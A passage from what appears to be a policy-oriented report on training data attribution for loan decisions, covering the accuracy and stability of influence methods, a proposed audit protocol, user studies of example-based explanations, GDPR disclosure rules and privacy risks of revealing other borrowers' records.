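Random variation between training runs can make the effect of a single loan very hard to measure. Suppose an applicant's score has a standard deviation of one percentage point between runs, and removing one loan from the training data lowers the score by 0.01 points on average. To measure that effect with a standard error half the size of the effect, the lender would need about 80,000 independent runs with the loan and 80,000 without it. If removing a group of loans lowered the score by a full point, eight runs with the group and eight without it would be enough for the same relative precision.

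Later work has answered much of the criticism that attributions are inaccurate. MAGIC, from Ilyas and Engstrom, makes near-perfect predictions, which suggests that many of the earlier errors came from approximations and uncontrolled randomness rather than from the idea of influence itself.

The second finding also looks less damaging now. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each training run as a random draw from all the models that the data could have produced, and ask how removing a record would change that distribution. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the ordinary influence function approximates this change, even when the loss has many low points. So the influence function may be a reasonable guide to the spread of models that retraining could produce, even if it poorly predicts any one retrained model.

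The finding about randomness has held up best. MAGIC avoids the problem by fixing the random seed. This makes its list of training examples accurate for one training run, but gives no reason to expect the same list from another run.

### Accuracy for tabular decision models

Logistic regression is the easiest case, because different seeds should lead to almost the same model and the same attribution. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested influence functions on logistic regression with images, emails, film reviews and sound recordings, after converting each item into a row of numbers. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training records, refitted the model and compared the actual effects with the estimates. The estimates were accurate for a model with 512 parameters trained on 40,000 film reviews, but fell well short of the true effects for one with 2,048 parameters trained on 1,800 pictures of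 dogs and fish.

The fix is to divide each estimate by one minus the record's leverage, which takes almost no extra computation. This same correction gave the exact answer for the third loan. The rescaled estimates followed the true effects closely on all the datasets. Even a bank with far more loans than parameters should apply the correction, because it can matter for unusual borrowers.

The evidence is more mixed for small neural networks. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) used four tabular datasets, including credit data from the scoring company FICO. They considered an outside party who has the training data and the finished model but can't repeat the original training. That party can continue training the finished model, once with a given record and once without it, and compare the results. Wei and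 colleagues did this for 100 records per dataset, averaged the results over 100 random seeds, and measured how closely faster methods agreed with them.

Simple gradient comparisons agreed well at first, but their agreement declined as the extra training continued. Influence functions showed steadier agreement but never reached the same peak. Agreement was much better for the tables than for images or text, where it was poor throughout. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first 10 or 20 seeds, which keeps the amount of computation manageable.

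Continued training, however, measures how sensitive the finished model is to a record, not how much the record contributed when the lender first trained the model. To test an applicant's claim that a false record caused a refusal, an auditor needs the original training procedure.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also tested a small network that predicts the strength of concrete from tabular data. They predicted how the whole range of outputs would change without a fixed part of the data, and their prediction was closer to the results of retraining than the original range was. In other experiments, they found records whose removal barely changed the average output but greatly changed its spread. For a lender, such a record would be a past loan that hardly changes an applicant's average score but makes the score vary more or less between training runs, and an ordinary attribution would rank that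 loan low.

### Accuracy for generative models

Results for generative models are weaker, and they come from models much smaller than today's commercial ones. Vary and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on about 4,700 passages from Wikipedia. EK-FAC, averaged over ten models, had a linear datamodelling score of 0.46. That is clearly better than chance, but the estimate for any particular passage could still be far off.

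Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the highest-ranked training passages are related to the output. They trained one model on the full training text and another on the same text without any of the sentences that had a certain grammatical pattern or supported a certain fact. They kept only the test items that the full model got right and the reduced model got wrong, since the missing sentences had evidently mattered for those items. They then counted how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences came from the removed set.

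For the largest grammar model, the best attribution method's share ranged from 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself" to 86% for sentences of the type "there are few cars". For facts, it was at most 35%. BM25, a plain keyword search, found the right sentences every time for reflexives and matched the best attribution method on one other pattern, but did worse on the rest. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by their influence on a correct statement minus their influence on a matching false one. Someone disputing an output will rarely have such a pair. When the ranking used only the correct statement, keyword search improved greatly on facts.

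A low share doesn't prove that an attribution is wrong. Of the sentences that one method ranked highest for facts, 66% mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both. A model may learn from such partial evidence. Still, an author who wants to show that an article taught the model a particular fact would often get a list without that article. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors could lead to unfair payments to rights holders and unwarranted blame. They also used only one seed, so they couldn't measure stability.

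Panda and colleagues tested a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, by adding 50 slanted examples about Joe Biden to its fine-tuning data. More than 60% of these appeared in the top fifth of f-INE's ranking, compared with 44% for LESS, a version of TracIn adapted to language models. A random ranking would put 20% there. More than a third of the examples still fell outside f-INE's top fifth, even though planted propaganda is probably easier to detect than the ordinary influence of one book among millions.

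Testing on a small model and applying the result to a large one is also risky. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) compared two language models from the same family, one with 1 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, and found that they shared 41.5% of their top-ranked training examples.

### Two training runs, two lists

Suppose the bank trains its model twice on the same loans, using a different random seed each time. The two models are equally accurate, and both refuse the applicant. The first model's attribution list starts with ten defaulted loans from one branch, while the second's starts with ten different loans. Each list may still be accurate for the model it describes.

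A list that is accurate for the model that made the decision may be enough to satisfy a duty to explain. But it is weak support for the claim that one particular past loan caused the refusal, since the bank could just as properly have used the other model. If the two models disagreed about the applicant, the applicant could challenge the refusal itself on grounds of predictive multiplicity.

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, measured how much lists of influential training examples can differ between runs. They trained small image classifiers on 1,000 handwritten digits, reaching accuracies between 95% and 100%, and compared the top tenth of each run's ranking. Two random lists would share about 10% of their records.

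| Method | Shared top records, different starting values | Shared top records, different data order |
|---|---|---|
| Actual leave-one-out retraining | 19% | 17% |
| Influence functions | 26% | 33% |
| TracIn | 56% | 79% |
| Representer points | 62% | 84% |

The leave-one-out figures are the most troubling because that row contains no approximation. The true influence of a single image in one run was almost unrelated to its influence in the next. The most stable method is also not necessarily the best. Representer points had the highest overlap here but were among the worst at finding deliberately corrupted data. A method can return the same list every time because it measures something other than influence, such as resemblance.

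Panda and colleagues found the same instability in a more recent test. They trained a model on images of digits twice, changing only the order of two images. One of these images had a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower score when it came later. Better methods can reduce the problem. For Llama-3.1-8B, scores from f-INE varied 64% less between three runs than scores from LESS. None of these figures comes from loan or job application data, so a bank shouldn't assume that its own lists overlap to the same degree.

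Averaging over several runs also makes lists more stable, as K and Søgaard found, but the result no longer describes the one model that refused the applicant. An average can also hide a real difference. In an example adapted from Panda and colleagues, removing loan A always lowers the score by 0.1 points, while removing loan B lowers it by one point in one run out of ten. The average effects are equal, but only loan A's effect is dependable.

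Attributions to groups of records should be more stable than attributions to single records. A group usually has a larger effect while the random variation stays the same, and one training run may rely on a certain borrower where another relies on a similar borrower in the same group. The practitioners whom Nguyen and colleagues consulted wanted stable attributions and generally preferred groups. But there is little direct evidence that group attributions are more stable. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which studies tabular foundation models trained on artificial data, treats it as an open question whether attribution to the source of the data is more repeatable than attribution to single training tasks.

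### Manipulation by whoever produces the list

Whoever produces an attribution can manipulate it, because they choose the output, the method, the seed and the length of the list, and each choice can change which records appear. K and Søgaard found that small changes to the damping constant changed influence-function scores a lot. A lender worried about a batch of badly recorded loans could therefore try several settings, or train several equally accurate models, and disclose a list that omits those loans, and every number in it could still be correct.

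People who supply training data may also be able to hide its effect. Rubinstein and Hopkins describe corrupted records whose influence the standard formula underestimates, so a search for suspicious data would miss them. Their rescaled version of the formula detects these records. An auditor can guard against both problems by committing to a method in advance and independently recomputing at least part of the attribution.

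### A minimum test protocol

The following protocol is for a tabular decision model that the auditor can retrain. Its quantities are practical choices based on the studies above, and no regulator has endorsed them.

1. **Fix the choices.** Before anyone sees a list, the lender writes down the output, the meaning of a positive value, the method and its settings, the seed of the deployed model and the number of records to show.
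2. **Measure the noise.** The auditor retrains on the full data with 20 seeds and records how much the applicant's score varies. With logistic regression, it should hardly vary.
3. **Remove the listed records.** Using the same 20 seeds, the auditor retrains without the listed records, then without an equal number of random records, then without the records most similar to the applicant. The report should give the average change in each case and say whether the decision flipped.
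4. **Compute the linear datamodelling score.** The auditor retrains on 100 random halves of the data with two seeds each and corrects for noise. For a single applicant, 100 subsets leave an uncertainty of roughly ±0.1, but the same retrained models can serve every other applicant too.
5. **Plant errors.** In a copy of the data, the auditor adds records with false outcomes, including near-copies of the applicant's file, and counts how many the method ranks near the top.
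6. **Compare lists.** The auditor computes the list for at least five of the models from step 2 and reports what share of records the lists have in common. If the share is low, the lender should report on groups or state that the list holds only for the deployed model.

This takes about 280 retrainings, or less than five hours for a model that trains in a minute. An auditor who has only the finished model and the data can replace retraining with continued training in steps 2 and 3, but must then describe the result as sensitivity. For a large generative model, only the developer can run most of these steps, and even the developer could not feasibly retrain the model hundreds of times. The parties to a dispute would have to rely on tests of smaller or fine-tuned models, and those tests would have to meet the court's standards for expert evidence.

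The law appears to set no numerical threshold for any of these results, such as a minimum correlation or a minimum overlap between runs. An auditor can still reject a list of loans if removing them changes the applicant's score no more than removing random loans does, because the lender then has no evidence that the listed loans affected the decision.

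## Whether affected people understand explanations by example

A list of past loans can pass every test an auditor runs and still be meaningless to the applicant. Only user studies can show whether applicants understand it, but most of the relevant studies tested similar-case explanations rather than attribution. Most participants were judging decisions about strangers or invented people, and people trying to understand a real refusal rarely take part. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI in the justice system, similarly found that evaluations cover efficiency and task performance well, but comprehension and lived experience much less.

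### Decisions about loans, insurance and reoffending

In *It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) showed participants fictional cases in which a computer had denied someone something, such as a loan, a promotion or the cheapest car insurance. In one scenario, the insurer tells a driver, Sarah, that it based its decision on thousands of past cases, and that a similar customer, Claire, had an accident within a year. Other versions gave a feature-based explanation, a counterfactual explanation, or statistics about people of the same age, gender, income or occupation. Participants rated whether they understood the process, whether it was fair and used appropriate factors, and whether the person deserved the outcome.

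In one online experiment, 325 adults in the UK each saw 12 cases with a single kind of explanation, or with none. The kind of explanation made little difference to their ratings. In a second experiment, 65 people saw the same person refused by four lenders or insurers, each with a different kind of explanation. Participants rated the explanation that cited a similar case below the counterfactual explanation on fairness and on the choice of factors, and for loans also on whether the person deserved the refusal. The first experiment is closer to what an applicant sees when dealing with one bank, and the second to what they see when shopping around.

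Comments from 19 people who talked through the cases in a laboratory help explain the low ratings. One objected that a past employee's poor performance after a promotion didn't mean that the next candidate would also fail. Another thought the lender should look at ability to repay, "not characteristics of others who couldn't pay back the loan". Some wanted to know how many past customers the computer had used. Participants were more willing to accept a refusal when the explanation identified something the applicant could realistically have done differently, which a similar case doesn't do.

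In *Explaining Models* (2019), Dodge, Liao and colleagues trained a real model, a logistic regression, on records of Florida defendants to predict who would reoffend. They then asked 160 American crowdworkers to each rate the fairness of six predictions. The model used only a few broad facts about each defendant, and many defendants had identical inputs, so the case-based explanation usually gave the number of past defendants with the same inputs and the percentage whose outcome matched the prediction. Participants rated predictions explained this way as less fair than those with feature-based or demographic explanations. The differences fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and they appeared only after the researchers adjusted for participants' existing opinions.

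Participants often thought the numbers were too weak. One complained that the software had compared a defendant with only 22 others, of whom "only a little over 50% reoffended". The complaint was reasonable, because for 16% of the defendants in the test data, most of the identical past defendants had the opposite outcome to the model's prediction. For 24%, between 45% and 55% of the identical past defendants had reoffended. A low fairness rating in such cases may mean the reader has understood the explanation well.

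Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, tested whether explanations help people understand a model, notice when it is uncertain, and trust it more when it is right than when it is wrong. They asked 782 people to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and 561 to predict whether an area of forest was mainly spruce or fir. Each person made 32 predictions, first alone and then again after seeing the model's prediction. Some also saw the most similar training records, one of two feature-based explanations, or a counterfactual.

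The results differed greatly between the two tasks. In a pilot study, 83% of people said they knew more about reoffending than about forests. For reoffending, the most successful explanation showed how far each fact about the defendant had moved the prediction. For forests, many explanations achieved none of the three aims. Most loan applicants know their own finances well but very little about credit scoring, so it isn't obvious which task is the better guide.

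### Studies in which examples helped

Examples have worked better with pictures. In *Nearest-neighbor is more useful than feature attribution in improving human accuracy*, 320 lay people and 11 experts classified photographs with help from an AI system. The photographs included dog breeds and some images that the researchers had altered to mislead the system. Seeing similar training images improved people's accuracy more than feature-based explanations did.

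This advantage may not carry over to loans. Most people can judge whether two photographs of dogs show the same breed. With two loan files, a reader can see that the incomes are close and the balances are not, but cannot tell which difference matters. Su and colleagues list about ten studies in which examples improved users' understanding, performance or trust, and they also think examples work best for images and text.

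Examples may still help when the data are tables of figures. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked people to think aloud while making predictions with AI advice in two tasks, one using tabular data and the other text. Participants became more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong if they were given feature-based explanations, and less likely if they were given examples.

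The same property of examples could produce both this result and those of Binns and Dodge, which seem to contradict it. Suppose a model predicts default, and the five most similar borrowers include two who repaid. A loan officer who sees this has a reason to doubt the prediction, and that doubt counts as a success in an experiment on reliance. An observer asked whether the refusal was fair has the same doubt and gives a lower rating, which looks like a failure. A feature-based explanation of the same prediction could list short employment and a high balance, and seem convincing to both.

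Participants in the experiments on accuracy and reliance also had a different role from refused applicants, because they had to decide whether to follow a model's advice. A refused applicant has no such choice, and wants to know why the bank said no and what can be done about it. Refused applicants are also unhappy with the outcome, which can affect their other answers. In an online experiment with 929 people by Christina Pfeuffer and co-authors, whether the outcome was favourable predicted ratings of fairness and trust better than any other single factor, including how transparent the system was. Since every case that Binns and colleagues wrote ended badly for the person, low ratings in that study are weak evidence of how well people understood the explanations.

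### Whether faithful examples would do better

Su and colleagues object that none of the case-based explanations in the three less favourable studies was faithful to the model. They are right. Claire was fictional, and Sarah's premium didn't come from a model. Dodge and colleagues did use a model, but it was a logistic regression, which doesn't decide by looking up identical defendants. If participants disliked untrue explanations, they might not dislike true ones.

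The objection helps attribution less than it seems to. Participants couldn't check whether the examples were faithful, so they can't have rated them lower for being unfaithful. They were reacting to the idea of judging one person by what happened to another. An accurate attribution would confirm that the model had done something like this, which would give an applicant who thinks it unfair more reason to complain.

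Faithful explanations could show people different records, which might help. If a bank decides by a simple vote among the 25 most similar borrowers and shows all 25, the majority always agrees with the decision. Cases like those in Dodge and colleagues' data, where the examples favoured the opposite decision, would not arise. But a vote of 13 to 12 would still look like a poor reason to refuse somebody.

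With attribution, faithful examples may be harder to understand than unfaithful ones, because influential records don't have to resemble the applicant. The applicant in the three-loan example would need an explanation of how a past loan to someone with more existing loans could determine the refusal.

Su and colleagues' standard also excludes most attribution methods. They class influence functions as unfaithful because these only estimate a record's effect after training. That is too harsh for logistic regression, given how accurate the corrected estimates can be. Wrapper Boxes can meet the standard, but Su and colleagues' tests do not show whether people understand the explanations any better.

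A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle this question. Researchers would train a credit model on data that included some false defaults, then give lay participants one of three lists for the same refusals: the most influential loans, the most similar loans, or loans picked at random. They would ask participants what had caused each refusal and whether anything looked wrong. If people given random loans answered as well as people given influential ones, accurate attribution would not have helped them.

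### What practitioners want from attribution

*Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues, 2023) used interviews and a survey to study attribution itself, but the participants were practitioners. The researchers recruited ten people through their own contacts. Six built models and four used them at work, mostly in healthcare or human resources. None took part as the subject of an automated decision, and none was familiar with attribution.

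The developers wanted it for finding mislabelled or unusual data, though one doubted that a single record from a large dataset would be informative. The users' wishes varied more. Those who worked with chatbots wanted to learn how to ask better questions. A doctor wanted a similar-case explanation, showing training cases like the patient's, to judge how far to trust the model. But the doctor hardly had time to look at explanations, and called a back-and-forth exchange with the system "absolutely unrealistic".

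Nguyen and colleagues then turned the interviews into a list of possible attribution tasks, such as finding the records that would change the model most if they were removed, or if they were given more weight in training. They put these tasks to 31 people, again model developers, who wanted a tool that could adapt to their own hunches while they searched for a fault. These preferences are a weak guide to what a bank should send a refused applicant, who has no model to repair and will probably read the explanation once. The doctor's lack of time may be the finding most relevant to applicants, who are also busy.

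### Explanations that discourage a challenge

An explanation can satisfy people without informing them. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a court case in which the judge had used AI. Some participants read how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. Participants gave all ratings on a seven-point scale. ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, gives the main results.

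| Rating | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

Feeling respected by the court accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. This result is not unique to AI, since people who think a human judge has treated them fairly are also less inclined to protest. But a court can show respect with an explanation that is of no use in an appeal.

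Fewer appeals could be a good result if the people who give up had no case. The release doesn't report whether the explanations had a different effect on people with good grounds for appeal, and whether an explanation fulfils a duty to enable challenge depends on that effect. Suppose a bank refuses 100 applicants, ten of them because of a false record. Without an explanation, 40 applicants complain, including four of the ten. With one explanation, 20 complain, including two of the ten. With another, 20 also complain, but they include eight of the ten. A survey of trust and intention to complain might not distinguish these two explanations, although the second leads many more of the wrongly refused applicants to complain.

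Other research also finds that trust is a poor measure. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) describes two user studies of predictive policing. In one, explanations that combined formats raised people's stated trust more than other kinds did. No explanation in either study improved appropriate trust, which roughly means trusting the system as far as it deserves. The researchers suggest that participants may have overestimated how well they understood the system. Binns and colleagues had already warned against choosing a style of explanation that exploits people's biases to make decisions seem more just.

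Explanation by example looks somewhat better when judged by its ability to prompt a challenge than when judged by its fairness ratings. A few of Dodge and colleagues' participants questioned the data behind the model, and almost all of them had seen either case-based or demographic explanations. The other explanations drew attention to the facts that the model used. An applicant who suspected the data would still need some way to find out whether the suspicion was justified.

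### What a usable presentation would contain

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) starts from the conclusions people draw from an explanation. For example, a bank tells an applicant with $4,000 in the account that $14,000 would have been enough for approval. The applicant plans to save the difference over two years, assuming that being two years older won't affect the decision and that saving more than $14,000 won't hurt. If the model is complicated, either assumption may be false, and the explanation wouldn't show this.

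An Explanation Card states the limits of an explanation. The provider has to work these out, so the applicant doesn't have to guess. In the sample card for a refused loan, the advice is to open a savings account and keep at least 100 Deutschmarks in it (the data are old). The card adds that this advice holds as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, that housing and other credit make no difference, and that a change of job might. Günther and colleagues designed cards for counterfactual explanations and for SHAP, a common feature-based method, and argue that cards could help companies comply with parts of the AI Act.

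The same approach could work for attribution, with different false conclusions to prevent. A reader who sees a few past loans may assume that those loans decided the matter, that they predict what the reader would have done, or that becoming more like the borrowers who repaid would be enough to get the loan. Here is a possible card, with invented figures, for the applicant with a 62% risk score at a bank that refuses loans above 50%:

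| | You | Past loans that raised your score most | Past loans that lowered your score most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of loans | | 420 | 310 |
| Time in current job | 2 years | Under 3 years | Under 3 years |
| Credit card balance | €6,000 | €5,000 to €8,000 | €5,000 to €8,000 |
| Savings | €500 | Under €1,000 | Over €5,000 |
| Borrowers who did not repay | | 48% | 12% |
| Your score without these loans | | 54% | 66% |

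> We would have refused your application even if we had trained our model without the 420 loans that raised your score most. The model learned from these loans, but they do not show that you would have failed to repay or that more savings would have changed our decision. We trained the model ten times, and these 420 loans raised your score by 6 to 10 points each time.

The card uses two groups of loans instead of a long list of individual loans. Grouping keeps the card short, addresses the question about how many customers the bank had used, and makes the effect large enough to measure. It also avoids showing any one borrower's file, though privacy law may still limit what the bank can disclose. A bank that did show individual loans would do best to show three or four, including at least one that counted in the applicant's favour.

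Putting the applicant's own figures in the first column makes the differences easy to see. The two groups differ mainly in savings, which an applicant would probably miss in two separate descriptions. The card includes the sentence about savings because the contrast could lead applicants to a conclusion that the attribution can't support. If the bank wants to tell the applicant what would have led to approval, it has to compute a counterfactual explanation and add it to the card. Without one, the card would give the applicant nothing to act on, which is the fault that Binns and colleagues' participants found in demographic statistics.

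The retraining figures could easily have been worse. If the 420 loans had raised the score in six of the ten runs and lowered it in four, the bank would have to state this on the card, and might reasonably decide not to use the card. Grouping loans also hides individual errors, such as one false default among the 420, so an applicant who disputes the data needs more than this card.

Some applicants will object to a bank using other people's loans at all, and no choice of examples will answer that objection. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people need to know a system's purpose and the values behind its use, as well as how it works. For a bank, that means explaining in a sentence or two why it relies on past borrowers and how it checks that this is fair.

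Before sending out such a card, the bank should test it on people who know nothing about credit models, using questions with right and wrong answers. Would the bank have approved the loan without the 420 loans? Would €5,000 in savings have been enough? The correct answers are "no" and "you can't tell from the card". If many readers answer "yes" to the second question, the warning about savings has failed and the bank needs to rewrite it, even if those readers say they trust the decision.

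## Showing a person other people's records

A full attribution for a refused loan would show the applicant what other borrowers earned, what they owed and whether they repaid it. For a rejected job application, it would reveal other people's applications. The borrowers gave the bank this information to get a loan, and few would expect a stranger to receive it.

The GDPR protects the people whose records would be shown, as well as the applicant. Under Article 15(4), a person's right to a copy of their own data must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others. Recital 63, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, applies the same limit to access in general and includes trade secrets among the protected interests. It also says that the controller should not refuse all information because of these interests.

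### The ruling on third-party data and trade secrets

The woman in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* had good reason to doubt the explanation she received. The credit agency told her it had weighted certain facts about her equally, and the information it gave her implied that her credit standing was very good. But the refusal was based on a profile that rated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

The Vienna court handling her case therefore wanted an explanation that she could check, and appointed an expert to specify what it should contain. The expert wanted the agency to disclose her data, the formula and the values it had assigned to her. So that she could verify these, the expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, all calculated by the same rule. Advocate General Richard de la Tour's advisory opinion to the Court of Justice, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2024),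 describes this list as at least 25 comparable cases that are not anonymised.

Such a list contains people the same rule scored, so it is not an attribution. It would help her see whether the agency treated similar people alike, but not whether a model learned from bad data. But both kinds of list contain other people's financial details, so the same legal obstacle applies to both.

The Vienna court suggested showing the third-party data only to a judge or the data protection authority, who would check the explanation on her behalf. It also acknowledged that she would then not see details she might need to challenge the decision herself.

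The Court of Justice adopted a version of this idea. A controller that believes the information it owes contains other people's data or trade secrets must give that material to the competent authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. It can allow no more disclosure than the applicant's right to an effective remedy requires. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret, because a member state can't decide the result of the balancing in advance.

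A bank therefore can't refuse to explain a decision just by citing other borrowers' privacy. However, the ruling only covers information that the bank owes, and Richard de la Tour thought this should not, in principle, include third parties' data. If a counterfactual explanation is enough, the bank probably owes no list of past loans and has nothing to submit. If the bank relies on an attribution as its explanation, or needs one to prove its explanation is accurate, the ruling seems to require it to submit the list. This is an inference, since the case didn't concern training records.

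The same procedure applies if the bank calls its loan file a trade secret, and the bank can't decide alone that secrecy prevails. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A loan file could well qualify, and an attribution might also reveal which data suppliers the model depends on.

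### How much an attribution gives away

The most direct evidence comes from Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*. They trained logistic regressions on 2,000 hospital records and on 2,000 census records, the latter to predict who earned more than $50,000, and measured influence exactly, by retraining. They then tested an attack by someone who already has a person's details and wants to know whether that person is in the training data. The attacker submits those details as a new case and checks whether the most influential records returned include that person's.

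| Group | Share of the data | Record returned in top 1 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, everyone | 100% | 10% | 21% | 28% |
| Census, Asian or Pacific Islander | 3% | 21% | 40% | 48% |
| Census, Black | 10% | 9% | 16% | 19% |
| Census, under 20 | 5% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Hospital, everyone | 100% | 33% | 63% | 75% |
| Hospital, Asian American | 0.6% | 33% | 70% | 95% |
| Hospital, children up to 10 | 0.2% | 61% | 100% | 100% |

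This attack produces no false alarms, because only real training records can appear in the list. Unusual people are often the most exposed, since the model has few other records to learn the same pattern from. But belonging to a minority doesn't always increase the risk. Almost nobody under 20 earned more than $50,000, so the model could predict this group's incomes without relying on any one person's record. The figures for the smallest groups are rough, because 0.2% of 2,000 records is only four children in each training set.

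A bank can't assume that its records are safe because its file is much larger. As Shokri and colleagues enlarged the training data, the share of records exposed fell slowly, but the number exposed rose.

An attacker can also submit one case, then submit each returned record as a new case. The largest set of records that led to one another averaged 167 on the census data and 228 on the hospital data, and the attacker usually recovered slightly more than that. About three quarters of the census records never appeared in another record's list, so this attack couldn't reach them. A more mathematical attack recovered 1,790 of 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, each described by 2,048 numbers, but less than 5% of the census or hospital records. Both attacks need many invented applications, which a bank can limit by explaining only real decisions to people whose identity it has checked.

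Attribution also tends to select people whose privacy is already at risk. In tests on nearest-neighbour models, *WaKA* (2024) found that records with very high or very low attribution values tended to be the easiest for an attacker to identify as training data.

Publishing the influence values without the records may not be safe either. *Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when developers score public data by its usefulness for a private dataset, and found that the scores alone were enough to infer who was in the private dataset. TRAK scores, which average over all the private records, gave better protection than similarity-search scores, but were still highly vulnerable when the private dataset was small.

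Counterfactual explanations can also leak other people's records, especially when the bank builds them from real cases. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (Babaei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested NICE, a method that finds the nearest past case with the opposite outcome and copies its values until the decision changes. On data about reoffending, each counterfactual exactly matched three training records on average. On home-loan data, which describe each person in more detail, there were almost no matches.

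They then tried to identify people in the training data from a collection of counterfactuals, without access to the model. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the attack scored between 0.60 and 0.69 on the reoffending data, which cover about 6,000 people, and close to 0.5 on the larger home-loan and income datasets. The highest score was against a method whose counterfactuals never matched a real record, so using invented examples doesn't remove the risk when the dataset is small. An employer with a few hundred past applicants therefore has more reason to worry than a large bank.

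However, a score near 0.5 is weak evidence about the people whose records the bank does show, because it averages over everyone in the training data, and most of them never appear in any explanation. When Babaei and colleagues used a method that returns a real past case, the attack on the home-loan data scored only 0.53, even though most of the counterfactuals were exact copies of someone's record.

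### Removing names

The simplest way to protect past borrowers is to delete their names. Deleting names leaves the attribution true but often does little to hide who the borrowers are. Suppose a bank with 100,000 past borrowers shows an applicant one influential loan. The borrower was a woman in her early thirties who worked as a nurse, lived in the applicant's postal district and did not repay. If these facts are unrelated to one another and the invented shares below are right, the applicant can quickly narrow down who she might be.

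| Fact shown | Share of borrowers who match | Borrowers left |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 1 in 2 | 50,000 |
| Aged 30 to 34 | 1 in 10 | 5,000 |
| Lives in the district | 1 in 100 | 50 |
| Works as a nurse | 1 in 25 | 2 |

A fifth fact, such as the purpose of the loan, would often narrow the matches to one person. An applicant who knows a nurse of that age at the same bank may learn from the record that she defaulted. If two borrowers match and both defaulted, the applicant learns this about both. Lists of the loans that raised a score are likely to contain many defaults, so this will happen often.

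Real records can also reveal whom they describe. *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (Vo, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that sex, date of birth and ZIP code together identify 87% of Americans. *Multi-Objective Optimization-Based Anonymization of Structured Data for Machine Learning Application* (2025) reports that, in a standard set of 1,000 German credit records, someone could identify between 698 and 959 people by matching the records with another source, depending on how high a risk counts as exposure.

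### Other ways to mask the records

A bank can group similar records by showing value bands instead of exact figures, and show a record only if at least *k* − 1 others look the same, which researchers call *k*-anonymity. Vo and colleagues measured how many counterfactual examples for the German credit data exactly matched one person in another version of the same data. The share was 24% and 27% for two existing methods, and 0.2% for their own, which sorts each number into at most four bands. But about two thirds of the groups of identical-looking examples still had only one value for a sensitive fact, often because the group had a single member. Deleting examples that looked like no other improved protection but left far fewer valid explanations.

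Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2022), in *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations*, found that making only the explanations *k*-anonymous, rather than the whole dataset, preserves more of their quality. With attribution, if the bank hides one influential borrower among nine similar ones, it also risks presenting nine records that had no effect on the decision. It should form the group first and then retrain the model without any of the ten, so that the figure it reports measures the whole group's effect.

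A typical borrower chosen from the file is still a real person, so *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) calls for synthetic cases with a mathematical guarantee of privacy. A synthetic borrower can illustrate a pattern in the bank's data, but the model never learned from that record, so the bank has no influence to report. The bank would also have to tell the applicant that the case is invented. Another option is to mask a real case. For medical images, *Towards Privacy-preserving Explanations in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) requires a masked case to keep the signs of disease that made it relevant. In a loan record, the relevant facts may also identify the borrower.

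**Noise.** Differential privacy limits how much any published result can depend on one record. If *D* and *D*′ are two versions of the loan file that differ in a single record, then for every set of possible results *S*,

Pr(result from *D* is in *S*) ≤ *e*^ε × Pr(result from *D*′ is in *S*) + δ

Small values of ε and δ mean strong protection. Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026) explain in *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* that this protection is hard to combine with attribution, which is meant to measure the dependence on single records that differential privacy suppresses.

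A common way to provide the guarantee is to add random noise whose typical size is the largest change one record could cause, divided by ε. If one loan could change a published influence figure by at most one percentage point and ε is 1, the typical error is one point. The card for the refused applicant could still report that 420 loans had raised the score by about eight points, but the noise would hide a single loan's effect of 0.01 points. The bank's choice of those 420 loans would also need protection, because it depends on private data.

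The bank would also have to prove the one-point limit. For influence functions, TracIn, TRAK and Data Shapley, Fu and colleagues found no such limit that holds for every dataset. Damping and averaging make the values smoother in practice but guarantee nothing about the worst case. The exception in their survey was a nearest-neighbour method that considers only a restricted neighbourhood of records.

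Showing the original list only to an auditor, authority or court keeps the explanation truthful, but the applicant has to trust someone else's check. In lawsuits over the misuse of trade secrets, EU law lets a judge restrict documents to a small group that must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers. A court hearing a dispute about an explanation might use the same arrangement, if national procedure allows it, so that the applicant's lawyer could inspect the disputed loans.

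### Who may receive the full list

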